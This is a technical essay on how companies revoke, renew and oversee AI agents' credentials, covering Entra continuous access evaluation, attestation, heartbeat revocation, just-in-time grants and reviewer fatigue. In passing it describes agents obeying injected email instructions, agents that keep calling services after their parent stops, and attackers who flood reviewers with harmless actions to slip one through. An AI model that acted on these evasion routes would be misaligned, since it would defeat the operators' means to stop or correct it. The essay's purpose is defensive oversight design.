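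Entra sends such notices in five cases: when someone deletes or disables an account, changes its password, turns on multifactor authentication for it or revokes its refresh tokens, or when Microsoft's risk system rates the user as high risk. Some services also keep a copy of the company's location rules and apply them to each request.

Passing this check shows only that the service has received no notice about the agent's account. CAE lets access continue without such a notice, like an access review set to keep access when no reviewer responds. If the company forgets about the agent, no event occurs, so Entra sends nothing.

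A notice also ends the credential but may leave the grant in place. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can mark an application as compromised, which makes Entra revoke its access and forces its users to sign in again. To prevent new sign-ins, the administrator needs a separate policy that blocks risky applications. Without that policy, a program that signs in with its own key could presumably do so again within seconds.

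### A common language for events

Microsoft based CAE on the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an open standard that lets products from different companies exchange this kind of news. The idea began with a Google blog post, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version of CAEP in September 2025, together with the Shared Signals Framework, which handles delivery.

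One system, the transmitter, sends a message identifying a subject, such as a user, device or session, and what has changed. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential, a device that no longer meets company rules, and a change in risk level between low, medium and high. The subjects may be "human or robotic users", so the standard can cover AI agents.

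The receiver decides how to respond to the message, and might end the session, restrict it or ignore the message. There is no event type for an agent that nobody wants any more, but an administrator who concludes this can send a session-revoked event and give the reason in a text field.

Companies also can't assume that two products exchange every type of signal. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but does not require a product to support all of them. A company that wants risk levels to reach its mail service has to check that both the sending product and the mail service support them.

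### What ERNW measured

*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, examines tokens for 780 Microsoft services and other resources to see how many support CAE. The testers could read 740 of them, and only 33 of those, about 4.5%, supported CAE. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, showed no sign of support.

The testers then triggered each documented event at four services and sent a request every 10 seconds until the service refused.

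| What they tested | Usual time until refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10–40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |
| A high risk rating, even at the faster services | Often 2–5 minutes |
| A location rule, at any of the four | Immediate |

These figures are rough because there are only three measurements for each combination. They are well within the 15 minutes that Microsoft allows for, and for an Exchange Online mailbox even 5 minutes is a real improvement on an hour.

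The larger weakness is that the holder's software chooses, at each request, whether to ask for a CAE token or an ordinary one. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications regularly ask for ordinary tokens for services that support CAE. A thief with a refresh token can do the same. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports 38 sign-ins with CAE tokens over 30 days at one small organisation, all for three Microsoft applications.

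CAE covers less for programs that sign in as themselves. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for their requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its services, and only if the developer has opted in. If the mailbox agent has its own identity and calls Exchange Online directly, nothing ends its token early. Microsoft acknowledges that Entra's checks don't cover agents that use a fixed API key.

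### Longer tokens in exchange

CAE's long-lived tokens last 20 to 28 hours by default, according to a documentation change tracked by Daily.Entra.News' *What changed on this day* (2025). Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* notes list a 24-hour lifetime for programs with their own identity. Microsoft argues that because events now trigger revocation, the longer lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture".

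That holds if every good reason to stop triggers an event. Entra re-evaluates its policies whenever it issues or refreshes a token, so changes that no event covers are checked for about 24 times a day with an hourly token, but only once with a 24-hour token. ERNW notes that the list of events does not include removing someone's role or group membership. Microsoft says changes to groups and policies can take up to a day to reach the services, though it has cut this to two hours in some cases.

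A rough calculation shows how reliable the signals have to be. If the long tokens' lifetimes are spread evenly between 20 and 28 hours, a token has about 12 hours left on average at a random moment, compared with 38 minutes for an ordinary one. If a working signal takes 5 minutes, the average delay is shorter with long tokens only if signals fail, or no event exists, in fewer than about 1 in 22 cases.

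In ERNW's tests, only 7 of the 33 supporting resources issued long tokens, fewer than the policy suggests. An administrator can also bring a user's tokens back to 60–90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency, a rule for how often people must sign in again. Microsoft says this control does not apply to AI agents with their own identity. However, a company can switch CAE off for a particular program, which removes the early stop as well as the long token.

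### Attestation

Events concern accounts. *Attestation* produces evidence about the software or machine that is asking for a credential. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general design, also known as RFC 9334, as a way to learn whether the other end of a connection "is in an intended operating state". It has three parties:

1. The *attester*, such as the machine that runs the mailbox agent, produces evidence about itself.
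2. The *verifier* compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result.
3. The *relying party*, such as a credential issuer, reads the result and decides whether to go ahead.

The IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2020), an early draft, distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness. For example, a hospital system in the IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2021) refuses to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state. But even a machine in a perfect state may have no legitimate reason to receive those records.

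A machine could attest while healthy and present the same evidence after an intruder has changed the machine. The finished IETF document covers three ways to detect old evidence. The parties can compare timestamps on synchronised clocks, the verifier can send a random number that the evidence must include, or a third system can send everyone an identifier that changes over time. Each method shows that the evidence is recent at the moment of the check, but not whether the machine stays healthy in the hours that follow.

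### What SPIRE checks again at renewal

SPIFFE is a set of open standards for giving programs an identity, and SPIRE is software that implements them. SPIRE issues programs in a data centre short-lived certificates or tokens that usually last an hour. It runs a helper program on each machine, known in SPIRE as an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI.

A program gets its first identity in two stages. The helper first proves to a central server which machine it is running on. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that when a program on that machine asks for an identity, the helper looks up facts about the process from the operating system and hands over an identity if they match an entry an administrator has registered. The CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the first stage as a check on the infrastructure and the second as a check on how someone set up the program.

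Whether SPIRE repeats the full check at renewal depends on the stage, but for machines it often does. SPIRE 1.10.0 requires a helper to prove its machine's identity again at every renewal if the method of proof allows this. Some methods don't, such as the join token, a single-use code that an administrator generates. According to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*, the server validates the token when the helper first starts and afterwards only replaces the identity.

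SPIRE relies on the earlier check of the program itself. The helper examines a program when it connects, then keeps the connection open and uses it to send each new identity when the old one is due for replacement. The SPIFFE standard for this interface provides for this. According to a release history reproduced by Safety CLI, a software-security service, the helper closes the connection if the process fails a test of whether it is still running.

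If the mailbox agent runs for a year on one connection, it therefore receives at least 8,760 hourly identities based on a single check of the process. Any changes to the process after that check go undetected. Checking only once is reasonable because checks are fairly slow and most of the facts, such as which user account the program runs under, never change. A company that wants fresh checks can restart the program every night, which forces a new connection.

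Even a full check at every renewal would show little about how an AI agent behaves. Deochake notes that attestation in secure hardware shows which code was loaded, but not that anyone still authorises it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the emails it reads, all of which can change while the program file stays the same. After an agent obeys a malicious email, the operating system still treats it as the same process.

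### Heartbeats

Deochake's scheme makes each sub-agent's access depend on its parent, the agent that started it. The parent signs a short message every few seconds, and the sub-agent cannot use its credential without a recent message.

1. The parent derives a key for each sub-agent and issues a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. At a fixed interval, ten seconds by default, the parent signs a statement containing the number of the current interval. This is the heartbeat.
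3. When a sub-agent calls a service, the service sends a random number. The sub-agent signs it together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures, the tie between sub-agent and parent, and the heartbeat's age. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

When an operator stops the parent, its heartbeats also stop, and soon no sub-agent can pass step 4. Because a heartbeat credential lapses when heartbeats stop arriving, it is safer than an event signal when the network fails.

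Let *F* be the greatest age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, *h* the interval between heartbeats, and *ε* the clock error between parent and service. The longest a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops is

*F* + *h* + *ε*

With *F* at 30 seconds, *h* at 10 and accurate clocks, the worst case is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2. An ordinary one-hour token allows 3,600 seconds, or 90 times as long. If a parent stops at a random moment, its sub-agents keep their permissions for 30 to 40 seconds, or about 35 on average, compared with an average of 30 minutes for the token. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow adds 30 seconds to the worst case.

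Deochake also tested the scheme on 49 agents in four levels: one root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within the 20-second bound given by the settings. The slowest took 16.0 seconds, and the lowest level took no longer than the levels above it. In a smaller three-level test, an agent at the bottom lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound, which Deochake counts as a pass.

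In another test, five workers running on GPT-4o-mini kept making calls after their parent died. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 calls in 45 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost an hour. With heartbeats, 48 calls succeeded in the first 12 seconds and none after that. One worker, which had been told to ignore authentication errors and carry on, tried ten more calls, and the service refused them all. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by now, but because the service enforced the limit, it should also refuse calls from a more capable model without a fresh heartbeat.

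A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can sign heartbeats indefinitely, so the bound assumes that secure hardware protects the key. Heartbeats also can't cancel work that is already queued. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a service refused such work only when it had its own instruction to reject the old authority at execution time.

### The price of lapsing on silence

If heartbeats fail to arrive for forty seconds, every healthy sub-agent will freeze, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Isolated losses matter much less. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents, losing one heartbeat in ten led to a wrongful refusal rate of 0.15%. Sending heartbeats by two routes reduced that to 0.01%.

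The delivery network can do more damage than lost messages do. Deochake simulated agents that pass heartbeats on to one another. When each agent forwarded heartbeats to three others, some agents never received any, and services wrongly refused 10.8% of attempts, but there were no wrongful refusals when each agent forwarded them to five.

A parent can hand out heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, or a service can accept older ones for a grace period. Both methods keep wanted agents working but also let unwanted ones keep their access longer. With ten-second heartbeats, a grace period of six intervals extends the 40-second limit to 100 seconds.

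As with CAE, the faster check comes with a longer-lived token. Deochake suggests a lifetime of 24 hours, because the heartbeat now limits how long access lasts. A service that performs standard token validation but does not check the heartbeat would accept the token for the full 24 hours.

### What the three checks miss

A heartbeat proves that some program with the parent's key was running less than a minute ago. That program signs on a timer, 8,640 times a day at the default interval. Deochake says that the scheme "does not detect misalignment" and assumes that a person or a monitor will notice the trouble and stop the parent. The time this takes is added to the 40 seconds. In Deochake's example of a coding agent that produces faulty patches, the fault lies with the parent, which keeps vouching for all 50 sub-agents until someone stops it.

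The checks notice different changes to the mailbox agent:

| What changes | Event signals | Attestation | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator disables its account | Yes, where the service supports them | No | No |
| Someone replaces its program file | No | At the next full check, if the check covers the file | No |
| Its parent program stops | No | No | Yes |
| It obeys an instruction hidden in an email | Only if its risk rating rises | No | No |
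| The company no longer wants its mail answered | No | No | No |

The last row is empty because none of these checks use a source that contains the fact. A manager knows it, or perhaps it is recorded in the minutes of a meeting. Combining the checks fills other gaps in the table but not this one.

### Behaviour as evidence

Some designs try to fill the fourth row by watching what the agent does. Microsoft now builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a sudden rise in sign-ins, repeated failed access attempts, or access to a resource the agent doesn't usually use. A company can have Entra refuse tokens to agents with a high risk rating. These detections are all "offline", meaning Microsoft makes them after the event, so an agent may act on a bad instruction before its rating changes.

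A forgotten agent passes this test as easily as it passes Hartman's broker, but one that the company still needs may fail. The mailbox agent may sign in more often when invoices pile up at the end of the month, or read something unfamiliar when the company moves its supplier records to a new system. When Entra flags a person as a risk, that person can often clear the flag with a second form of identification, but for agents Microsoft offers only a block.

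An administrator can then mark the agent as safe, which also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. This is useful after a false alarm, but administrators who do it by habit gradually train the monitor to flag less activity.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ties an agent's authority to the evidence that once justified it. A piece of evidence *e*, such as a test result, counts at time *t* only if it meets two conditions:

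*e* counts = *e* is still valid at *t* **and** *e* applies to conditions at *t*

Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets and let it trade alone because of the results. Prices then begin to swing wildly. The results are still genuine, but they no longer apply because nobody tested the agent in such a market. The system removes them from the evidence, works out which claims about the agent still have support, and applies the company's policy to set a new level of authority. The agent might get a lower trading limit, need a person's approval for each order, or be allowed only to make recommendations. If the market calms down, the agent may regain authority, up to a ceiling that the user has set.

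This check comes closer than the others to testing whether the work should continue, because it can respond to changes outside the agent. It can also stop some queued work. Each level of authority has a number, so an order approved under number 41 fails if the number has reached 42 by the time a worker submits it. Shajari treats the output of behaviour monitors as evidence that feeds into policy, not as a decision.

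The rule will refuse some agents that would have done well, because it refuses whenever the evidence doesn't cover present conditions, even if nothing shows that the agent is unsafe. These refusals will tend to come when conditions are unusual, which may be when the company most needs the agent, for example to sell a falling position. Reducing authority in steps helps, because a policy could forbid new purchases and still allow sales. The rule could also renew an agent it should have refused, if the system fails to detect that conditions have changed or if nobody recorded the assumptions behind the evidence.

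Shajari ran a prototype through scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as intended, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the software follows its rules in one domain. They don't measure how often false refusals would occur in real work, which is what a company would most want to know about any check that looks at behaviour.

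Even a low rate of false alerts adds up when renewals are frequent. Suppose a company has 200 agents it wants to keep running on hourly tokens, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of renewals, the rate at which Anthropic's earlier classifier wrongly blocked its employees' actions. That makes about 19 false alerts a day, or 7,000 a year. If 20 agents a year do go wrong and the monitor catches each one once, only about one alert in 350 is real. The company can let every alert stop an agent and accept 19 interruptions a day, or it can have a person review the alerts, looking for a target far rarer than the ones people already miss in X-ray images.

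## Access granted for one task instead of renewed

Some companies try to avoid renewals by giving a person or program access only when a task needs it, and removing it when the task is done or a short timer runs out. This is called *just-in-time access*. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes it as requesting access for a set period, checking that the need is legitimate, and granting access only for that period. A company that does this for all its powerful permissions has *zero standing privilege*, meaning nobody holds those permissions between tasks.

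Granting access for one task works well for people, because someone who no longer needs access usually stops asking for it. An AI agent can keep asking without effort, and if software approves every request, the result is close to automatic renewal.

### One request in Microsoft's system

Suppose Jonas looks after a company's mail system and occasionally has to change a setting that affects every mailbox. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets the company make him *eligible* for an administrator role without giving him the role.

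1. An administrator makes Jonas eligible. He gains no new powers yet.
2. When he needs the role, Jonas picks it from a list and types a reason. He can also limit the request to particular resources.
3. Entra asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from his phone, unless he has already given one in that session.
4. If the role requires approval, the approvers get an email. According to Microsoft, they have 24 hours to approve, and after that Jonas has to submit a new request.
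5. Entra gives him the role within seconds.
6. When his time is up, Entra removes the role within seconds. The company chooses the maximum, from 1 to 24 hours.

Removal isn't always complete, because an application may have stored the fact that Jonas had the role. Microsoft warns that he might then keep his access to that application for a while.

If Jonas needs the administrator role for an hour twice a week, he holds it for 2 of the week's 168 hours. Someone who steals his session at a random moment probably won't get administrator powers with it. But if the role needs no approval and Jonas has already given his second proof of identity, the thief may be able to activate it.

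Approval and the typed reason are both optional. A company can also require a support ticket number, but Microsoft does not check it against any ticketing system, so an invented number would pass. In one example from Microsoft's documentation, a user requests a role for five hours through software. The reply reads "Granted", and the approval field is empty.

Google Cloud has a similar system, with grants of up to seven days (*Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*). Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* says that users can't approve their own requests and that an immediate request expires if no one answers it within 24 hours. In both systems, an unanswered request therefore gives no access.

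### The right to ask

Between tasks, Jonas keeps the right to ask for the role. This eligibility is a grant too, and Microsoft lets companies make it permanent.

If Jonas's role assignment has an end date, Microsoft emails him and the administrators 14 days before it and again the day before. Jonas can request an extension, which an administrator must approve. An administrator can also extend the assignment without a request or anyone else's approval, although the other administrators receive a notice. The company still has to decide whether to renew the assignment, and administrators can do this by habit too. According to Microsoft, an administrator who approves an extension can also change the assignment from eligible to active, which gives Jonas the role all the time.

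Google Cloud's version lists who may request each set of permissions. The list holds up to 20 entries, but an entry can be a group, so a single entry can make a whole department eligible.

Eligibility is still safer than holding the role. Jonas has to activate the role each time he wants it, and each activation leaves a record. If he hasn't activated it for a year, a reviewer has a good reason to remove his eligibility. This record is much less useful for reviewing an agent that requests access on a schedule, whether or not the access is needed.

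### What happened when people had to ask

ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023) lists more than 20 companies that have adopted just-in-time access to their cloud systems, including Netflix, Airbnb and OpenAI. Two of them have described what happened to access nobody was using.

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, removed all standing access to its Amazon cloud accounts. Engineers whose access expired had to request it again, usually with a short message or command. According to ConductorOne, which supplied the software, many didn't, and access fell by half. Spencer Sheehan of Instacart said, "People had been approving it every quarter, but they didn't actually need it." This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it fits what other companies' access reviews have found.

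Segment, which handles customer data for other businesses, found that its employees had not used 60% of their privileged access in the previous 30 days. It built a system in which a colleague from a fixed list approves each request. Li reports in *Access Service* that the number of people with privileged access then fell by 90%. Some of that drop came from people who still used the access but no longer held it all the time. More people used the administrator roles during a 30-day period than held them at the end.

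Segment kept some automatic renewal. For everyday work, employees can choose "activity-based" access, which expires after a period without use instead of on a fixed date. Segment doesn't offer this option for its more sensitive roles, which need a new approval from time to time.

At both companies, requesting access took a little effort, so a request was some evidence that a person wanted it. An automated request doesn't provide that evidence. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* explains that for a program or other nonhuman requester, a policy sets the justification and time frame in advance, and the request is an automated call. Even if the company stops caring about its accounts mailbox, the agent will still send the same justification tomorrow.

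### Requests that software approves

Companies have a strong reason to approve requests automatically. Sullivan and Zanardi (2024) warned in *JIT Happens*, a conference talk about Instacart's system, that too few people will adopt just-in-time access if requesting it is inefficient. C1 (2025), also known as ConductorOne, reported in a press release that Instacart automated 95% of its requests. Elsewhere in the release, C1 applies the 95% to privileged permissions, which is a different measure because a few permissions could account for most of the requests.

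Instacart also built Gadjit, a tool that uses a language model to score access requests. For low-risk roles, the score can lead to automatic approval, and people review the record once a year. Sheehan said the team had never disagreed with a decision Gadjit made.

Neither C1 nor Li reports how many requests were refused, so it is hard to tell whether the checks stop anything at all.

Zanardi argues that automatic approval removes the risk of rubber-stamping. It does remove bored approvers, but a rule, like Hartman's broker, can keep approving requests from an agent that everyone has forgotten. ConductorOne's account of the project advises companies to automate approval for teams that always request the same role, which is reasonable for engineers but risky for agents.

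SailPoint's *JIT Automation Policies* describes how AI agents get access for one task. The software first checks each request against the company's rules for automatic refusal, then against its rules for automatic approval. If an approval rule matches, the agent gets its credentials in the reply to its request. If no rule matches, the request waits for an administrator.

In one of SailPoint's examples, a data team can get read-only access to stored files for up to seven days at a time. An agent with the same rule could ask 52 times a year and never be without access. The company can limit the lifetime of each credential, but the settings SailPoint describes include no end date for the rule. **The rule is then the real grant, and it lasts until someone deletes it.**

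An administrator using Ping Identity's *PingOne Privilege* can create such a rule with very little thought while approving a single request, much as a programmer can tell a coding agent not to ask again.

Rules do have two advantages over people. A rule blocks a forbidden request every time, no matter how many requests came before it. Rules also let an operator stop an agent from one place, because a new refusal rule applies to the agent's next request.

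When people approve their own requests for access, exceptions can become routine. Many hospitals let staff open a patient's record in an emergency without the usual authorisation. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of one hospital's records system and found that staff used such access too often for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of the system's users opened records this way, and about half of 100,000 patient records were opened. Many of these users probably had good medical reasons, but the hospital could no longer assume that an emergency request meant there was an emergency.

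### An agent that asks forty times a day

Suppose a person has to approve each of the mailbox agent's 40 daily requests. The company no longer wants the agent, but the approver refuses only 5% of its requests. Anthropic's testers stopped a planted command at the same rate after 50 or more prompts.

When access is granted for one task at a time, a refusal stops only that task rather than ending the agent's access, as it would in a quarterly review. On an average day, the approver grants 38 of the agent's 40 requests, and the agent can ask again the next day. An approver who refused 60% would still grant 16.

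The agent may also repeat a request after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of approval, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time. A single approver would probably notice the repetition. But at Segment the requester chooses which listed colleague to ask, so an agent in a similar system could try a different one each time.

Frequent requests would be more useful if a refusal suspended the agent's eligibility until someone had investigated. With a 5% refusal rate, the first refusal comes after 20 requests on average, or half a day. But if the approver also refuses 1% of a wanted agent's requests by mistake, that agent would be suspended about every two and a half days.

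### Rules written in advance

A person could instead decide beforehand what an agent may never do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026, in the simulated day of 18 actions described earlier. Participants who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table compares them with participants who were asked about every action and those who were asked only about actions a model had not approved.

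| | Asked every time | Model screened first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the model-screened group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

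The rule-writing group was not fully randomised, because the study later added 19 people to its original 16 and recruited them for that group alone. The extra recruits did not create the gap between this group and the people asked every time, which was 25.0 points among the original 94 participants.

The result is weak evidence against firm rules, because people wrote so few of them. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule is essentially just-in-time access, since the agent has no permission until it requests it. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

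The firm rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they covered, or 67%, while people with "ask" rules refused only 33% of the ones they saw. The two sets of people and actions differ, so the rules may not have caused the whole gap. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

People also approved kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. Under "ask" rules, they later had to decide on 56 overreaching actions of kinds they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, and they had less cause to be careful because nothing real was at stake.

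Every request to read private information in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of them without blocking a legitimate request. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule. They couldn't have known what the agent would request, and people who set rules for an agent usually can't.

### Deciding when a task is over

Some designs tie an agent's credential to one task. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) describes a broker that gives each agent a new identity and a token for only the resource and action its task requires. The token lasts five minutes by default and expires when the task is complete. If the task takes longer, the agent can renew the token a limited number of times but cannot expand the token's permissions.

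Artis illustrates the benefit with 100 agents whose tasks take two minutes each but whose tokens last 15, so each token still works for 13 minutes after its task ends. Over 1,000 rounds a day, this adds up to more than 21,000 hours in which a thief could use a leftover token. If the rounds don't overlap, only 720 fit in a day, and the total is 15,600 hours. Five-minute tokens would cut the leftover time per task from 13 minutes to 3. To cut it further, something has to tell the broker that the task is finished.

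Artis doesn't specify what that should be. There are several possibilities:

| What ends the access | Who could keep it going | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A timer | Whoever can renew the token | It can cut off a slow task |
| The agent reports that it has finished | The agent, by not reporting | A crashed agent never reports |
| The program that started the agent reports it | That program | It may rely on the agent's own account |
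| An outside record changes, such as a support ticket being closed | Whoever keeps the record | Every task needs a record |

Most systems would need a timer as well as any of the others. An outside record is the hardest for an agent to influence, as long as the agent can't edit it. The issuer also has to check the record, which Microsoft doesn't do with the ticket numbers people enter.

These definitions suit a task with an obvious end, such as "export this month's invoices", better than an ongoing job such as "answer the accounts mail". If the company treated the whole job as one task, it would have to allow unlimited renewals or accept that the agent will stop partway through.

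The company could instead treat each email as a task that ends when the agent replies. This improves security, because a malicious email could misuse only a token meant for one conversation. But the company would no longer decide when the agent gets access. Anyone who emails the address, including a spammer, would start a new task, and with dozens of emails a day, an automatic rule would almost certainly approve each task.

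Artis argues that nobody can predict which systems an agent will need, because the same agent may take a different route each time. A token for a six-hour coding project must therefore give broad access from the start, or the agent must keep requesting more. Instacart's engineers expect agents to need access for only seconds at a time, which leaves no time for a person to approve it.

Surapani and colleagues would decide whether to allow access at every tool call, so that the system doesn't have to know when a task ends. They acknowledge that limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions remains an unsolved problem. For example, an agent might have permission for each of 5,000 separate reads and end up with a copy of an entire mailbox.

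A new task also resets Artis's limit on renewals, much as a new session could under Sweeney's draft. If the limit were one hour per task, a scheduler that started a new mail task every hour would keep the agent working all year. The broker checks each new task against a ceiling on what the application may ever grant, but Artis sets no end date for that ceiling.

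## Making renewal a fresh and independent decision

Whether a company renews an agent's access every quarter or grants it again for each task, the decision will stop an unwanted agent only if whoever makes it can tell that nobody wants the agent. A fresh and independent decision makes this more likely.

A renewal decision is *fresh* if whoever makes it looks at evidence produced since the last renewal. For the mailbox agent, that could be a sample of this quarter's replies. A description written when the agent started work and a list of earlier approvals are not fresh evidence.

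A decision is *independent* if the holder neither controls the decider nor supplies all the evidence, and if the decider does not repeat mistakes from earlier checks. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Two managers who read the same misleading description will probably both approve the agent, even if they never speak to each other.

A renewal can be fresh but not independent, or the reverse. Deochake's heartbeats are only seconds old, but the parent agent that signs them may be the one that has gone wrong. A manager in another department may have no connection to the agent but see only last year's paperwork. A new domain check for a website certificate does well on both, though it tests only control of the domain.

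### Asking about fewer renewals

People who answer fewer requests may read each one more carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer of a coding agent's actions. Software scored the risk of 125 actions and sent those above a chosen threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then began to tire. At review number *n*, the chance of catching a dangerous action was

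max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

So each review beyond capacity lowered the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reached 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
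| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer made the outcome worse in all three cases. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

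The simulation involved no people, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so the simulated reviewer had far more to find than someone renewing agents' access would. The simulation is a reason to test whether fewer requests help, but a company can't use it to decide how many to send.

Asking less often also lets an unwanted agent keep its access longer before the next decision. If renewals are quarterly and reviewers have the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, an unwanted agent keeps its access for 617 days on average. A yearly review would have to catch about 46% of unwanted agents to match that average. Reviewers who are asked less often might be attentive enough to reach that rate, but nobody has shown that they are.

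Asking less often is safer if limited to agents that can do little harm. A company with 200 agents might renew 150 low-risk ones yearly and the other 50 quarterly, which takes 350 decisions a year instead of the 800 needed to renew them all quarterly. Even with a perfect reviewer, an unwanted low-risk agent would last six months on average, instead of 45 days.

### Rotating reviewers and limiting consecutive renewals

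Yu and colleagues found that people approved more of AI agents' code over time, and they recommend rotating reviewers. They did not test rotation, but one of their results supports it. For 343 reviewers, they separated the effect of how many reviews a person had done from that of the calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers, while the date made little difference. A new reviewer is therefore likely to start out stricter than the person they replace.

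Swapping agents among the same reviewers may not help, since they were lenient with several agents, though not with human programmers' code. Giving them different work for a while might be more useful. Rotating reviewers also loses knowledge, because a new reviewer is less likely to know that the accounts department moved its mail elsewhere in May. The new reviewer still sees the earlier approvals unless the company hides them.

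Yu and colleagues also suggest flagging long runs of approvals for review. A company could go further and limit the number of consecutive renewals, as the *ERC-8370* plan does. For example, the grant could end permanently after three quarterly renewals, and anyone who still wanted the agent would have to apply for a new grant.

This helps if the new application gets more attention than a renewal. Suppose a reviewer catches 13.6% of unwanted agents at an ordinary renewal and 75% at the yearly application, about the rate Baumer and colleagues' students achieved without preset answers. Average unwanted access then falls from 617 days to about 220. If the company copies last year's application into the form and the reviewer treats it as a fourth renewal, the average stays at 617 days.

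### Separating the reviewer from those who gain

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists ways to keep people attentive when they oversee agents. One is to ensure that the reviewer does not benefit from the work under review. The accounts manager, for example, may like the mailbox agent because it saves the department a salary, even if suppliers complain about its replies. Another is to remove targets that reward volume, since a reviewer with a quota of renewals has a reason to approve them quickly.

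Independent review is difficult because the people who benefit from an agent also know most about whether anyone needs it. A security officer can see that the mailbox agent sent 2,000 replies, but not whether the company still wants to answer those suppliers. An outsider may also refuse renewal too readily, because someone else has to answer the mail when the agent stops.

A company can use both people by requiring the accounts manager to ask for the renewal and having the outsider decide. The manager's request is some evidence that the agent is still useful. The manager could write down what the agent does before seeing its description or the earlier approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing in advance like this to stop people from just agreeing with what they are shown. Writing this down takes a few minutes, and a manager who can't say what the agent does probably shouldn't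 renew it.

### Planting requests that people ought to refuse

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, a company has to plant requests whose right answer it already knows. Mitchell and colleagues call these requests canaries. For access renewals, the company could invent an agent with a plausible name, a departed owner and no recent work. It would connect the agent to nothing, so that approving its renewal does no harm.

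A few tests can identify a very careless reviewer. Someone who catches 75% of unwanted agents will almost never miss four planted ones in a row, while someone who catches 13.6% will miss all four more than half the time. Measuring the catch rate itself takes many more tests. If a company plants 40 requests among its 800 a year and reviewers refuse 13.6% of the planted ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The company can use that estimate to judge the review process as a whole, but not to rank individual reviewers.

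Planted requests may also improve attention by making bad requests less rare. If one real renewal in 200 is bad, adding 40 fakes raises the share of bad requests from 0.5% to about 5%. Frequent targets helped in the visual search research but also increased false alarms, so reviewers who have just missed a fake may start refusing agents that people need.

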